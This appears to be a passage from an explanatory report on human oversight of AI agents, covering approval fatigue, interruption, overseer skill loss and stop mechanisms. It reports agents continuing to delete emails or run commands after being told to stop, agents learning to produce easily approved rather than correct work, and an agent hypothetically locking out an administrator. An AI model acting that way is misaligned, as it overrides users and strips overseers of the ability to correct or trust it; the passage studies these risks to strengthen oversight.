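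Yan's experiment suggests that reducing fatigue by showing fewer prompts may not be enough to make people more careful. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to allow or refuse every action. For the second group, a model allowed the actions it classified as safe and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

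| | User decides on every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The model that reviewed actions referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so as a trigger it missed none, but users then approved nearly half of them. The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they approved even more of the unrequested actions. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that the system was already protecting them.

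Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user had not requested but might well welcome. The sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, so they provide little evidence about fatigue over a working day.

A person can let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to actively monitoring them. That is plausible, but an agent that runs without approval prompts also works for longer at a time, which leaves more opportunities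 to interrupt it.

An interruption, like any operator request, depends on someone noticing the problem in time. In 32% of the interruptions that Anthropic studied, people supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption suits an agent that is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it could not have stopped a deletion that took 9 seconds.

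### Fewer stops or better-prepared people

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Someone who approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing that work, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents will learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

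Their evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from research on other kinds of automation and AI use, along with developers' own reports. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test shows at most that people pay less attention within a session, and a break might restore their attention. To show that overseeing agents causes lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people over months, with a comparison group that kept doing the work by hand.

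Others mainly want fewer and better-placed stops. Anthropic holds that people can oversee agents without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends different levels of approval for different risks, so that users do not learn to approve without reading. Fewer stops also give people more time to read each prompt. By the fan-out formula, if each agent asks every 30 seconds and a person needs 10 seconds to check a prompt, that person can supervise four agents and do nothing else. If each agent asks every 20 minutes, the person can spend 2 minutes on each prompt and supervise 11.

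Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting agents act freely within set limits and reviewing a whole unit of work at once instead of each step. They go further by asking for measures that slow people down or keep them in practice. For example, users could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or regularly do the task without AI. Organisations could plant known errors to check whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

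Better-placed stops do not resolve the concern about skill, and may make it worse. A developer who sees only the few hardest decisions gets little practice with the ordinary ones, just as the Air France pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. Mitchell and colleagues' measures would help, but they take time, and users tend to dislike systems that make them think harder. The measures make most sense where a wrong approval could do serious damage that is hard to undo.

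### When nobody answers

A trigger is not enough when the person it hands control to is absent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent pause if its request gets no answer. Pausing is sensible before deleting a database, but an agent that pauses over every small question may waste a whole night. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, propose using transfer-of-control strategies like those of Electric Elves, adapted to account for permissions, uncertain results and whether the agent can reverse the action.

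Unlike Friday, a software agent can often carry on with another part of the task. For example, it can write and test a change while it waits for permission to install it. The designer still has to choose safe places to pause, because an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable.

### Stopping an agent and overruling a person

Automatic stop conditions are compatible with a person's right to stop the agent, because either is enough to stop it. When an automatic condition is added, the person can still stop the agent for a reason that no designer thought of. This arrangement causes some needless stops, which usually only delay the work.

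If a person has stopped the agent, the system should not restart it just because the system's measurements look normal. The person should normally be able to let the agent continue after an automatic stop, unless an organisation has decided that one user's approval is not enough.

People also need a way to stop an agent that works outside the model. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting emails from a real inbox and continued after being told to stop. Crane describes a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING"; the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. The agent has to interpret a typed message, but ending its process or cancelling its access does not depend on how it responds. Messages are still useful for changing a task midway. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests this with agents that use websites.

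Letting an agent take control from a person is more contested. Suppose an agent monitoring a company's servers detects that an administrator is about to delete a production database, and locks the administrator's account. If the deletion is a mistake, the lock prevents serious data loss. But the administrator may be removing stolen data or shutting down a system that attackers control, in which case the lock blocks the response to the attack.

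A false trigger therefore does more harm here than when the agent stops itself. The measurement is also less certain. A car can detect whether the driver is braking, but the agent has to judge whether somebody with the authority to give a command has a good reason for it. If the agent is faulty or an attacker has misled it, the same power lets it lock out the people who would correct it. Mirsky and colleagues argue that as an agent becomes more autonomous, it should still respect the limits its user has chosen.

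The case for machine takeover in a car depends on the driver having no time to act. People overseeing software can also have no time to act, for instance when a stolen account is being used to copy a company's files while the security staff are asleep. An automatic lock is then easier to defend if the organisation agreed beforehand to the condition that triggers it, the lock covers only that account, and a second person can remove it quickly.

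For most software mistakes, designers have a gentler option because they can often delay the action. A 48-hour delay on deletion protects the database from both the administrator and the agent, and nobody has to decide immediately which of them is right. A delay is less suitable for a message or payment that must go out at once, so designers still have to decide who may block it.
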